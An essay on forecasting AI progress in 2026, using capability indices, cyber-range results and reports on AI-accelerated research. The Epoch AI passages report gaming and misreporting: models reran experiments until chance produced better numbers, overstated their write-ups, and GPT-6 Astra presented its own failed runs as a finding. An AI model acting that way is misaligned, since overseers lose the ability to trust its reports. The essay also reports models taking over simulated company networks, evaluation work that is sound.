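Satoshi Tomokiyo keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. In October, he said people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

The ciphers may have been solved around the same time because they were similarly difficult. Clerks and officers had to encode and decode these messages by hand, which limited how complicated a cipher could be. But earlier models might have solved some of the ciphers if anyone had tried. Running a model from spring 2026 on the ciphers that people solved in the autumn would help distinguish between these explanations.

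#### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over its hardest network in every run they completed. That network had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

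The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. No defenders responded, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The two successes were at most eight months apart, because a public version of GPT-6 Astra already existed by October.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the hardest network, although its ECI score in Lee's comparison was close to GPT-6 Astra's (162 against 166). When an attack needs a long chain of correct steps, a small gain in general ability can take a model from never succeeding to always succeeding. A burst of interest can't explain the difference, because the same institute tried both models on the same network.

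### Do abilities rise together?

All three sequences would be easier to explain if a single ability drove them, and benchmark scores provide some evidence for this. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, which is why the ECI can summarise dozens of benchmarks in one number. Psychologists find the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests, and call what the tests share the *general factor*.

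Part of the correlation between AI scores comes from the passage of time, because any two scores that rise every year will be correlated even if developers raised them by unrelated work. A stricter test is to compare models from about the same date, and these have different strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the ECI for mathematics but 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. If a point means the same on both scales, Astra's mathematics was about five months of progress ahead of its software engineering.

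Researchers have also fitted a version of the index with four abilities instead of one. Its formula is equivalent to

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b))).

Here c is the score from guessing, b is the benchmark's difficulty and the four θ's are the model's abilities. Each a measures how much the benchmark draws on one of them. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

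- abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI;
- scientific knowledge and reasoning;
- long tasks in which a model acts as an agent;
- older question-and-answer tests.

This version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a version with one ability. Its dates for when models match people also varied widely by ability. At the end of August 2026, models had passed every human group in the comparison on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On agentic tasks, they were just reaching the level of skilled generalists, and the trend put them past committees of experts in mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, the trend put them past individual experts in spring 2027 but not past the top human performers until mid-2028.

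The dates are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of a test-taker with a benchmark. Without extra assumptions (for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything), repeated fits produced different versions of the four abilities. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten fits placed the human groups differently.

A general factor and several separate abilities can both exist. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.8 across models, and each has a standard deviation of 8 points. A model that is 10 points above average on one should be about 8 points above average on the other, with a typical error of 4.8 points. That error equals about four months of progress at the ECI's recent pace. Success in mathematics would be good evidence of progress in software, but only a rough guide to its timing.

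### What carries success from one task to another

Success can spread to other tasks through a rise in common ability. It may also spread because models reuse a method, developers train them on a type of task that several fields share, or people try more tasks after hearing of a success. The table lists a check for each.

| Cause | Tasks likely to fall next | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
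| Common ability rises | tasks of similar difficulty in many fields | whether older models fail with the same effort |
| A method is reusable | tasks to which the method applies | whether the later solutions use it |
| Developers train on checkable tasks | tasks a computer can mark | whether tasks that need judgement lag behind |
| More people try | tasks that models could already do | whether older models succeed when someone tries them |

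#### Common ability

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that one improvement in pre-training lay behind several of the year's gains. METR had found a jump in OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text. The jump began around March 2026, when OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud as the result of two years of research coming together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pre-training, applied two years of accumulated ideas and then scaled the models up quickly. The model that solved Navier–Stokes would have been one of the results.

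gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, and does not claim to know that it is true. It has an important consequence for forecasts. Two years of delayed improvements can arrive only once, so the pace of 2026 would partly be catching up, and successes might become less frequent after it.

#### Reusable methods

Several problems can fall at once when solving one also solves the others. In every dimension, the local smoothing conjecture implies two other famous conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Proving local smoothing therefore settled all three. Counting them as three separate successes within a day would produce a cluster that is not evidence of AI's speed.

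More often, a proof contributes a technique that mathematicians must first understand and adapt. Tao said in March that people value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Alpöge's proof may contain such an advance, but Williams writes that it is too long and rough to tell yet. Its ideas therefore probably did not help with VP ≠ VNP a few days later.

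A way of working with a model can spread much faster than a mathematical technique. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of Alpöge's account, he started Claude in an easier setting, then steered it towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end. Other mathematicians can try the same approach on their own problems without understanding the proof.

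#### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning suits coding and mathematics, but Newsroom America reports that it is harder to use when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when finding out takes a long time. Deciding what to research next is one example.

The three sequences of 2026 all involve tasks with results that can be clearly checked. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, a correctly deciphered letter becomes readable, and an attacker either controls the network or doesn't. Developers may have become better at training models for such tasks, in which case the sequences would be little evidence about tasks without a clear check. A clear check is also not enough to make progress speed up. A computer marks WeirdML too, but progress on that test did not speed up.

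#### More attempts

News of a success encourages people to try similar tasks, and cheaper computing lets them try more often. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of succeeding, the share of problems solved after A attempts on each is

1 − (1 − p)^A.

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve about 10% of problems if it gets two attempts at each, and 87% if it gets 40, without being any more capable. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so many more attempts became possible even without a rise in interest.

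In software security, it is hard to separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of greater ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, and that partners in the company's Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix them. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model. The more capable model and the organised search began together, so the count alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed to the increase.

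### Where success has not spread

P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The question is still open, and although AI has produced results on two related questions, neither settles it. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a new algorithm for 3-SAT, which is faster than the hypothesis allowed but still far too slow to count as quick. Anthropic has also posted a Lean proof, credited to a Claude model, for VP versus VNP, the algebraic version of P versus NP. Mathematicians had not checked the proof by 24 November, as Linford reports in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (2026).

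If AI hasn't solved P versus NP within a few weeks of a first success on another problem, that is weak evidence that it won't. In the difficulty example, 45 of the 100 problems are still unsolved when solutions are arriving fastest.

Epoch AI found that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Its test with the board game Earthborne Rangers measures whether a model gets better by playing repeatedly and learning from its mistakes. In July, Epoch AI had found little evidence that models did. Later models may have changed this, but skill at a complicated game evidently does not guarantee an ability to learn from experience.

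#### Epoch AI's own work

None of the models in Epoch AI's November test of staff work met the employee standard. An October round of testing gives more detail on how models fall short. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A task is ready for automation when a model meets 100% of them.

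The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a cluttered chart.

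A model that meets 65% of the requirements across a set of tasks may fully complete far fewer than 65% of the tasks. If a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one independently, it must meet 96.6% of them on average to have an even chance of meeting them all. Based on how steeply scores on two benchmarks rise with the ECI, a rough estimate is that going from 65% to 96.6% would take about 11 months at the September pace if the test were as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 29 months if it were as shallow as WeirdML. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may have met the easier requirements first, which is a reason to expect the longer wait.

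The unevenness also appears within a single company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) showing that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided. They failed 75% of the time on complex programming for *inference*, the software that runs finished models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this kind of profile "jagged". He finds that Fable 5.2 often matches a human expert but is well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

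### Time horizons on tests and at work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the time horizons at 80% reliability that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap between tests and work to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work.

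He also gives larger ratios for the frontier as a whole. An extrapolation from the ECI puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The 26.7-hour figure is converted from the ECI, not measured by METR. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. At METR's doubling times of 89 and 131 days, that horizon would have grown to between 6 and 8 hours by September, roughly 30 to 40 times OpenAI's internal figure. Much of the 133-fold gap therefore comes from the conversion between the ECI and time horizons, but the smaller gap that Naam finds for matched models remains.

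Naam lists three objections to his own argument. One is that the ECI may not be the best measure, though the comparison with METR's figures partly answers this.

Another possibility is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data he used. But a 33-fold lead would be five doublings, or 15 to 22 months of progress, and Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly equal scores at the top of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR assessment that found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That finding is about the pace of progress, so it can be true even if models reliably complete only short tasks in ordinary work. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, as Naam complains, Anthropic made METR redact the most important evidence.

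The most damaging objection is that some tasks are impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks in a company's daily work from the instructions given, a model would have to complete 94% (0.80 / 0.85) of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. On a METR-style curve with a steepness of 0.8, this would make the measured horizon 5.7 times shorter, so correcting for it would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 6-fold. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 80% of the time. Benchmarks contain fewer such tasks because their designers try to remove them.

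Comparing horizons at 50% reliability is less sensitive to this problem, since that horizon would shorten by a factor of only 1.6 if 15% of tasks were impossible. OpenAI's figure of a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's tests put Mythos Preview's horizon above 16 hours in May, so the gap is still at least about sevenfold.

These calculations put horizons on METR's test at roughly 6 to 40 times those at work. If horizons at work also doubled every 131 days, as they do on the test, they would reach a given length about one to two years later than the test did. Naam believes the delay is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. Impossible tasks could also explain the slow rise, since a model that already does nearly all the possible ones has little left to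 gain. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, sees the Riemann proof as a sign that dangerous systems are close. Williams thinks it equally possible that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that a model could prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The results from Epoch AI and OpenAI support a middle position, in which models' abilities have spread well beyond mathematics but the models are not reliable at whole jobs.

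### Successes that people announce and failures that they don't

Most lists of AI's successes leave out the failed attempts. OpenAI's 706 results in October are impressive however many problems it tried, but without that total, a forecaster can't tell how likely a model is to solve a particular problem picked in advance. The success rate would be 71% if OpenAI had tried 1,000 problems, but 1.4% if it had tried 50,000.

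Unreported failures also make success in one field seem more likely to spread to others than it is. Suppose a company tries 20 problems in each of ten fields, solving ten in each of three fields and none in the other seven. If it announces only the 30 solutions, readers will conclude that AI succeeds wherever people apply it.

Lists fixed in advance avoid most of this bias. Tomokiyo compiled his list before the autumn, so the ciphers on it that remain unsolved show what AI could not do. The UK institute reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the network that later models beat. The Riemann hypothesis is also less affected by this bias than most results, because people named it as a warning sign years before anyone knew whether AI would prove it.

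Choosing which tasks to test can also hide successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. That left only tasks that models still failed, so the choice of tasks partly determined the result of "none." To track how fast AI takes over the work, a forecaster should count the chart task as solved.

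## Revising a forecast after a barrier falls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, when the September trend line for the ECI stood at 168, and the model scored 174. A forecaster who had expected an ECI of 190 at the end of May 2028 then had to decide how far to move that date. The same six steps work for any result that arrives early, whether it is a score or a proof:

1. Find what the old forecast implied for the day of the result, using a version saved beforehand.
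2. Measure the surprise against the forecast's usual error.
3. List the possible explanations, including a fault in the measure.
4. Give each explanation the probability it deserved before the result, and multiply by how well it predicted the result.
5. Recompute the date under each explanation.
6. Name the next observation that would separate them.

### How surprising was a score of 174?

Without a saved forecast, people tend to judge progress by mood. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on trend in 2025 but seemed like a flop to the public. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 convinced thousands of programmers that everything had changed. Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, more than four points below the line that Epoch AI later fitted for that date. Programmers may well have been right that the model was far more useful to them,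 but that was no reason to change a forecast of the ECI.

Fable 5.2 can be compared with a saved forecast from Epoch AI, whose interval gave a new record-setter about a 5% chance of scoring 173.9 or more that day. If we treat the upper half of the interval as half of a bell curve, the typical error is 3.7 points, and Fable 5.2 beat the forecast by 1.7 times that. With about seven new records a year, a surprise that large should occur about once every three years even if nothing has changed.

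Epoch AI changed its statistical method five days earlier, which may explain part of the surprise. If the change added three points to the strongest models, as the revision of GPT-6 Astra's score might suggest, the trend line is also three points higher on the new scale. It would then reach 190 in mid-March 2028, eleven weeks sooner, without any faster progress.

### Three explanations and their dates

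If the scale did not move, the 174 could be scatter around the old trend line, a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old pace, or the start of a faster pace. For the last case, we assume the pace doubles from 14.2 to 28.4 points a year.

To compare these explanations fairly, we have to work out what each one predicted without using the result. We could choose a step size that matched the six-point surprise perfectly, but we could do the same for any other score. The only earlier break in the index, in September 2024, brought both a faster pace and a jump of 4.7 points between the two fitted lines, so we can assume a step of that size, give or take three points. A doubled slope predicts a score between 168 and 174, depending on when it began after the last model in the fit. We can treat every start date from 9 June to 9 November as equally likely.

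| Explanation | Predicted score on 9 November | Chance of scoring 174 | Reaches 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the old line | 167.9, give or take 3.7 | 2.7% | end of May 2028 |
| One-off step, old slope | 172.6, give or take 4.7 | 8.1% | late December 2027 |
| Slope doubled | 170.9, give or take 4.0 | 7.3% | early June 2027 |

The third column gives the chance of a score that rounds to exactly 174, so all the numbers are small and only their ratios matter. The result was about three times as likely under either a step or a new slope as under scatter. It hardly helps distinguish the step from the new slope, although the dates they imply for reaching 190 are more than six months apart.

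### From the surprise to a new date

Bayes' rule combines these chances with the probabilities the forecaster held before the result:

new probability = (old probability × chance of the result) / (sum of the same product over all explanations).

The old probabilities, or *priors*, need a justification. The index had one break in the 39 months from March 2023 to June 2026. If breaks continue at that constant rate, the chance of another in the following five months is 12%. Because one event is weak evidence, a forecaster might raise this to 20%, split equally between a step and a new slope, which leaves 80% for scatter. The products are then 0.8 × 2.7 for scatter, 0.1 × 8.1 for a step and 0.1 × 7.3 for a doubled slope. Dividing each by their sum gives 58% for scatter, 22% for a step and 20% for a doubled slope.

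The date under each explanation is also uncertain. The September interval, from October 2027 to November 2028, corresponds to a typical error of about four months. We can use the same error for the step and half of it, about two months, for the doubled slope, because a line twice as steep gains the same number of points in half the time.

| Priors: scatter / step / slope | After the score of 174 | Chance of 190 by the end of 2027 | Middle date |
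|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 58% / 22% / 20% | 37% | March 2028 |
| one third each | 15% / 45% / 40% | 65% | late September 2027 |
| 30% / 10% / 60% | 14% / 13% / 73% | 81% | end of June 2027 |

The chance of reaching 190 by the end of 2027 was about 11% on the September line alone. All three forecasters should therefore bring their dates forward, but these still differ by more than eight months even though the forecasters saw the same score. They began with different priors, and one result isn't enough to settle the disagreement. Publishing the priors at least shows readers where the disagreement comes from.

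The assumed noise matters as much as the priors. If Fable 5.2 would have scored only 171 on the September scale, all three explanations predict that score about equally well, and the first forecaster's probabilities barely move, to 77%, 10% and 13%. If the 13 scores used to fit the line were exact, the typical miss would be only about 1.4 points. A score of 174 would then be more than four typical misses above the line, too far to reasonably attribute to scatter.

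GPT-6 Astra is another check because it came out between the last model in the fit and Fable 5.2. If the slope had doubled on 9 June, the line would have reached 168.6 in early September and been above 173 by early November. Astra scored 166 at first and 169 under the new method, so a doubling as early as June looks unlikely.

### The observation that would separate them

For 9 May 2027, six months after Fable 5.2, the three explanations predict frontier scores of about 175, 181 and 188. The gaps between these scores are almost twice the typical error, so the best model of that spring should rule out at least one explanation. For 1 January, a step and a doubled slope predict 176 and 178, which are too close to tell apart.

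A winter without a new record would also be informative. If 174 was scatter, the old line does not reach it until mid-April 2027, so several months could pass before the next record. The forecaster should write these predictions down now, because by May it will be easy to misremember them as matching whatever happened.

### Forecasting linked milestones together

A ministry may need to know whether two milestones will both arrive before its plan runs out. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being reached by a certain date. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If one shared cause decides both, they arrive together or not at all, and the chance of both is 50%. For cases in between, suppose the two arrival times follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. The chance of both is then

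1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

| Correlation between arrival times | Both by the date | At least one by the date | Second, once the first is known to arrive by the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 65% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 1 (one shared cause) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A planner who multiplies separate forecasts together will underestimate both the chance that all the milestones arrive together and the chance that none arrive. The last column also shows why a first success should change forecasts for related milestones that it did not help cause.

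In practice, it is easier to forecast within each explanation than to guess a correlation. For example, the forecaster who began with one third on each explanation might consider a second milestone, that a model will meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee by the end of 2027. Illustrative chances for this milestone are 10% under scatter, 40% under a step and 90% under a doubled slope. Averaged using the forecaster's revised weights, the second milestone has a 56% chance and an ECI of 190 has a 65% chance. Multiplying the two gives a 36% chance of both. Working out the chance of both within each explanation and then averaging gives 46%, because fast progress makes both milestones likely.

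#### Why five benchmarks are not five pieces of evidence

The same link between results makes evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a new model beats expectations on five benchmarks, and each result is three times as likely if progress has sped up as if it hasn't. A forecaster who starts with a 10% probability of a speedup and treats the results as independent multiplies the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and ends at 96%.

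But all five scores come from one model, and at a correlation of 0.6 they count as only about one and a half independent results. The odds should therefore rise by a factor of about 5, which moves the forecast from 10% to only 36%. Testing the same model on a sixth benchmark would add almost no evidence. A strong model from another developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, adds much more, though an error in the index could raise both models' scores.

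### AI research done by AI

A success in mathematics or hacking makes other milestones more likely mainly because it is evidence of general progress. AI that does AI research could directly cause them to arrive sooner by speeding up the work that produces every later model. In November 2026, the best evidence that this speedup had begun came from inside one company.

#### What METR found at Anthropic

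METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined the company's data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. The public estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

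Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Published ECI scores allow a rough check. The table covers the period from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Fable 5.2 and splits it at the best model available in early October 2025.

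| | Points a year before | Points a year since | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 12.9 | 24.4 | 1.9 |
| Best model from any developer | 14.8 | 21.8 | 1.5 |

If the change of method inflated Fable 5.2's score by three points, the ratios fall to 1.7 and 1.3. The agreement with METR is reassuring, but the two calculations are only partly independent because they share many models and tests. Anthropic also began the second period more than three points behind OpenAI and ended it at the top, so some of its faster progress was catching up. A forecast of when any developer reaches 190 should therefore use the smaller ratio, 1.4. Starting from 174 at 1.4 times the September slope gives a date of the end of August 2027.

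METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, but that growth would have to speed up to explain an acceleration, because steady growth would only sustain a steady pace.

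Anthropic redacted most of the reasons behind the 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to avoid helping rival developers, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check that scores rose but mostly can't verify why.

#### Why a doubling is a large claim

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to be to double the pace of capability growth. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double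 the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If they normally supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, if labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her guess to about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

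A tenfold speed-up is hard to achieve because AI would have to cut research time by nine tenths. If a fifth of the work got no faster, research could speed up at most fivefold, even if the rest took no time. Someone who doubts that AI has removed so many bottlenecks should also doubt the doubling, or that AI caused most of it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

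#### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Five days after METR's report, the group behind *AI 2027* revised its forecast of when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

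They interpret METR's figures to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7). They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
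|---|---|
| Extend the rise in models' "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research tasks are | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model in which AI multiplies progress by 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

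The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so an error in either would shift the dates in several rows at once.

The last method treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if AI's true effect were 1.7 times or more, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. A forecaster who gave the larger effect a 4% probability before the report would raise it to only 20% afterwards, while one who started at 20% would raise it to 60%.

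Lifland and colleagues reasonably reply that their 4% was a mistake. They take the miss as a sign that the model was wrong, and list adjustments that might fix it. Others were less surprised. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. But Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. A prior between 4% and certainty is defensible, and the predicted date depends heavily on which prior is used.

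#### Google's finding and its chief's statement

In October, Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, with AI automating some components while people remain involved. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

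The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later gave AI more credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

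The two statements can both be true. AI may now do a large part of the work while ideas become harder to find, so the company needs AI's help just to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains made after October. Still, the index did not speed up, and a measured index is stronger evidence than an interview with a company's chief.

Google's finding doesn't refute METR's either, because the two companies may differ in how they use AI and how strong their internal models are. But it is evidence against a forecast in which AI has already accelerated every leading developer.

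#### Can a model invent a training method?

Epoch AI directly tested a harder ability, whether a model could make a research discovery alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours, without internet access, to invent a training technique that would improve on a strong baseline. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns by teaching itself from its earlier mistakes.

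On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Its version also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced Epoch AI's figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better numbers, and both write-ups overstated the results, so a person would have to check everything.

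GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably learned about the human method in training, but neither matched it. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method. So carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, in addition to coming up with one.

The test covers only one invention, and a model that fails it can still speed up researchers by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs. METR also examined newer, unreleased models. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. A sceptic can reply that METR focused on well-specified tasks, where benchmarks are most favourable to AI. If research depends on judgement that AI still lacks, the need for people will still limit its pace, however fast the coding goes. The results best fit AI that speeds up human researchers considerably but cannot yet replace them. They don't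 show whether the speed-up will compound, as it must for the 2027 dates to hold.

#### What this does to the date for 190

Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could support the view that capabilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and then returned to the old pace. That view is harder to maintain when Anthropic's internal models are included. METR's report is therefore some evidence, beyond the score of 174 itself, for a lasting change in pace rather than a single jump. Google's steady index and Epoch AI's test weaken the case for a lasting change.

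Suppose these findings together are twice as likely under a doubled slope as under either other explanation. A larger factor would risk counting the same Anthropic models twice. For the forecaster who began with 80% on scatter, the probability of scatter falls from 58% to 49%, that of a step falls from 22% to 18%, and that of a doubled slope rises from 20% to 33%. The middle date for reaching 190 becomes January 2028, with an 80% range from May 2027 to September 2028. The chance of reaching it by the end of 2027 is 47%.

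None of the three explanations allows for a slowdown. Reserving a 10% probability for a slowdown that delays the milestone beyond 2027 lowers the 47% to about 43%. The forecast has moved by more than four months since September, but nearly half the probability is still on the old line.

### Errors to avoid

Mistaking a burst for a new slope would have caused a large forecasting error in March 2023. GPT-4 scored about three points above the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to models of its kind. A forecaster who took this as the start of a trend twice as steep would have predicted an ECI of 140 for April 2024, which was 12 points too high. The error would have been five points if the forecaster had treated the score as a one-time step up with no change in slope, and two points if they had treated it as scatter around the existing trend.

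Dismissing a burst as noise would have been the bigger mistake in December 2024, when o1 scored well above the same trend line. At the old pace, the line would not have reached 150 until June 2027, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025. The two cases looked similar at the time, and spreading the probability over several explanations would have prevented the worst error in both.

Moving the threshold after the event is harder to notice, especially when the result is close to it. Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI-driven progress. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research significantly, but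 by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its public statement was defensible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November, while the company wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it. When the uncertainty is far wider than the gap to the threshold, people can choose the answer by choosing a baseline or an indicator. The rule has to specify both in advance, as well as whether a central estimate is enough or the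 company must be confident.

The same risk applies to the question about 190, because Epoch AI may change the index again before a model reaches that score. The question already has a rule that only a model's score in the first published ECI table to include it counts, so a forecaster cannot reopen the question if a later recalculation lowers a winning score to 189.
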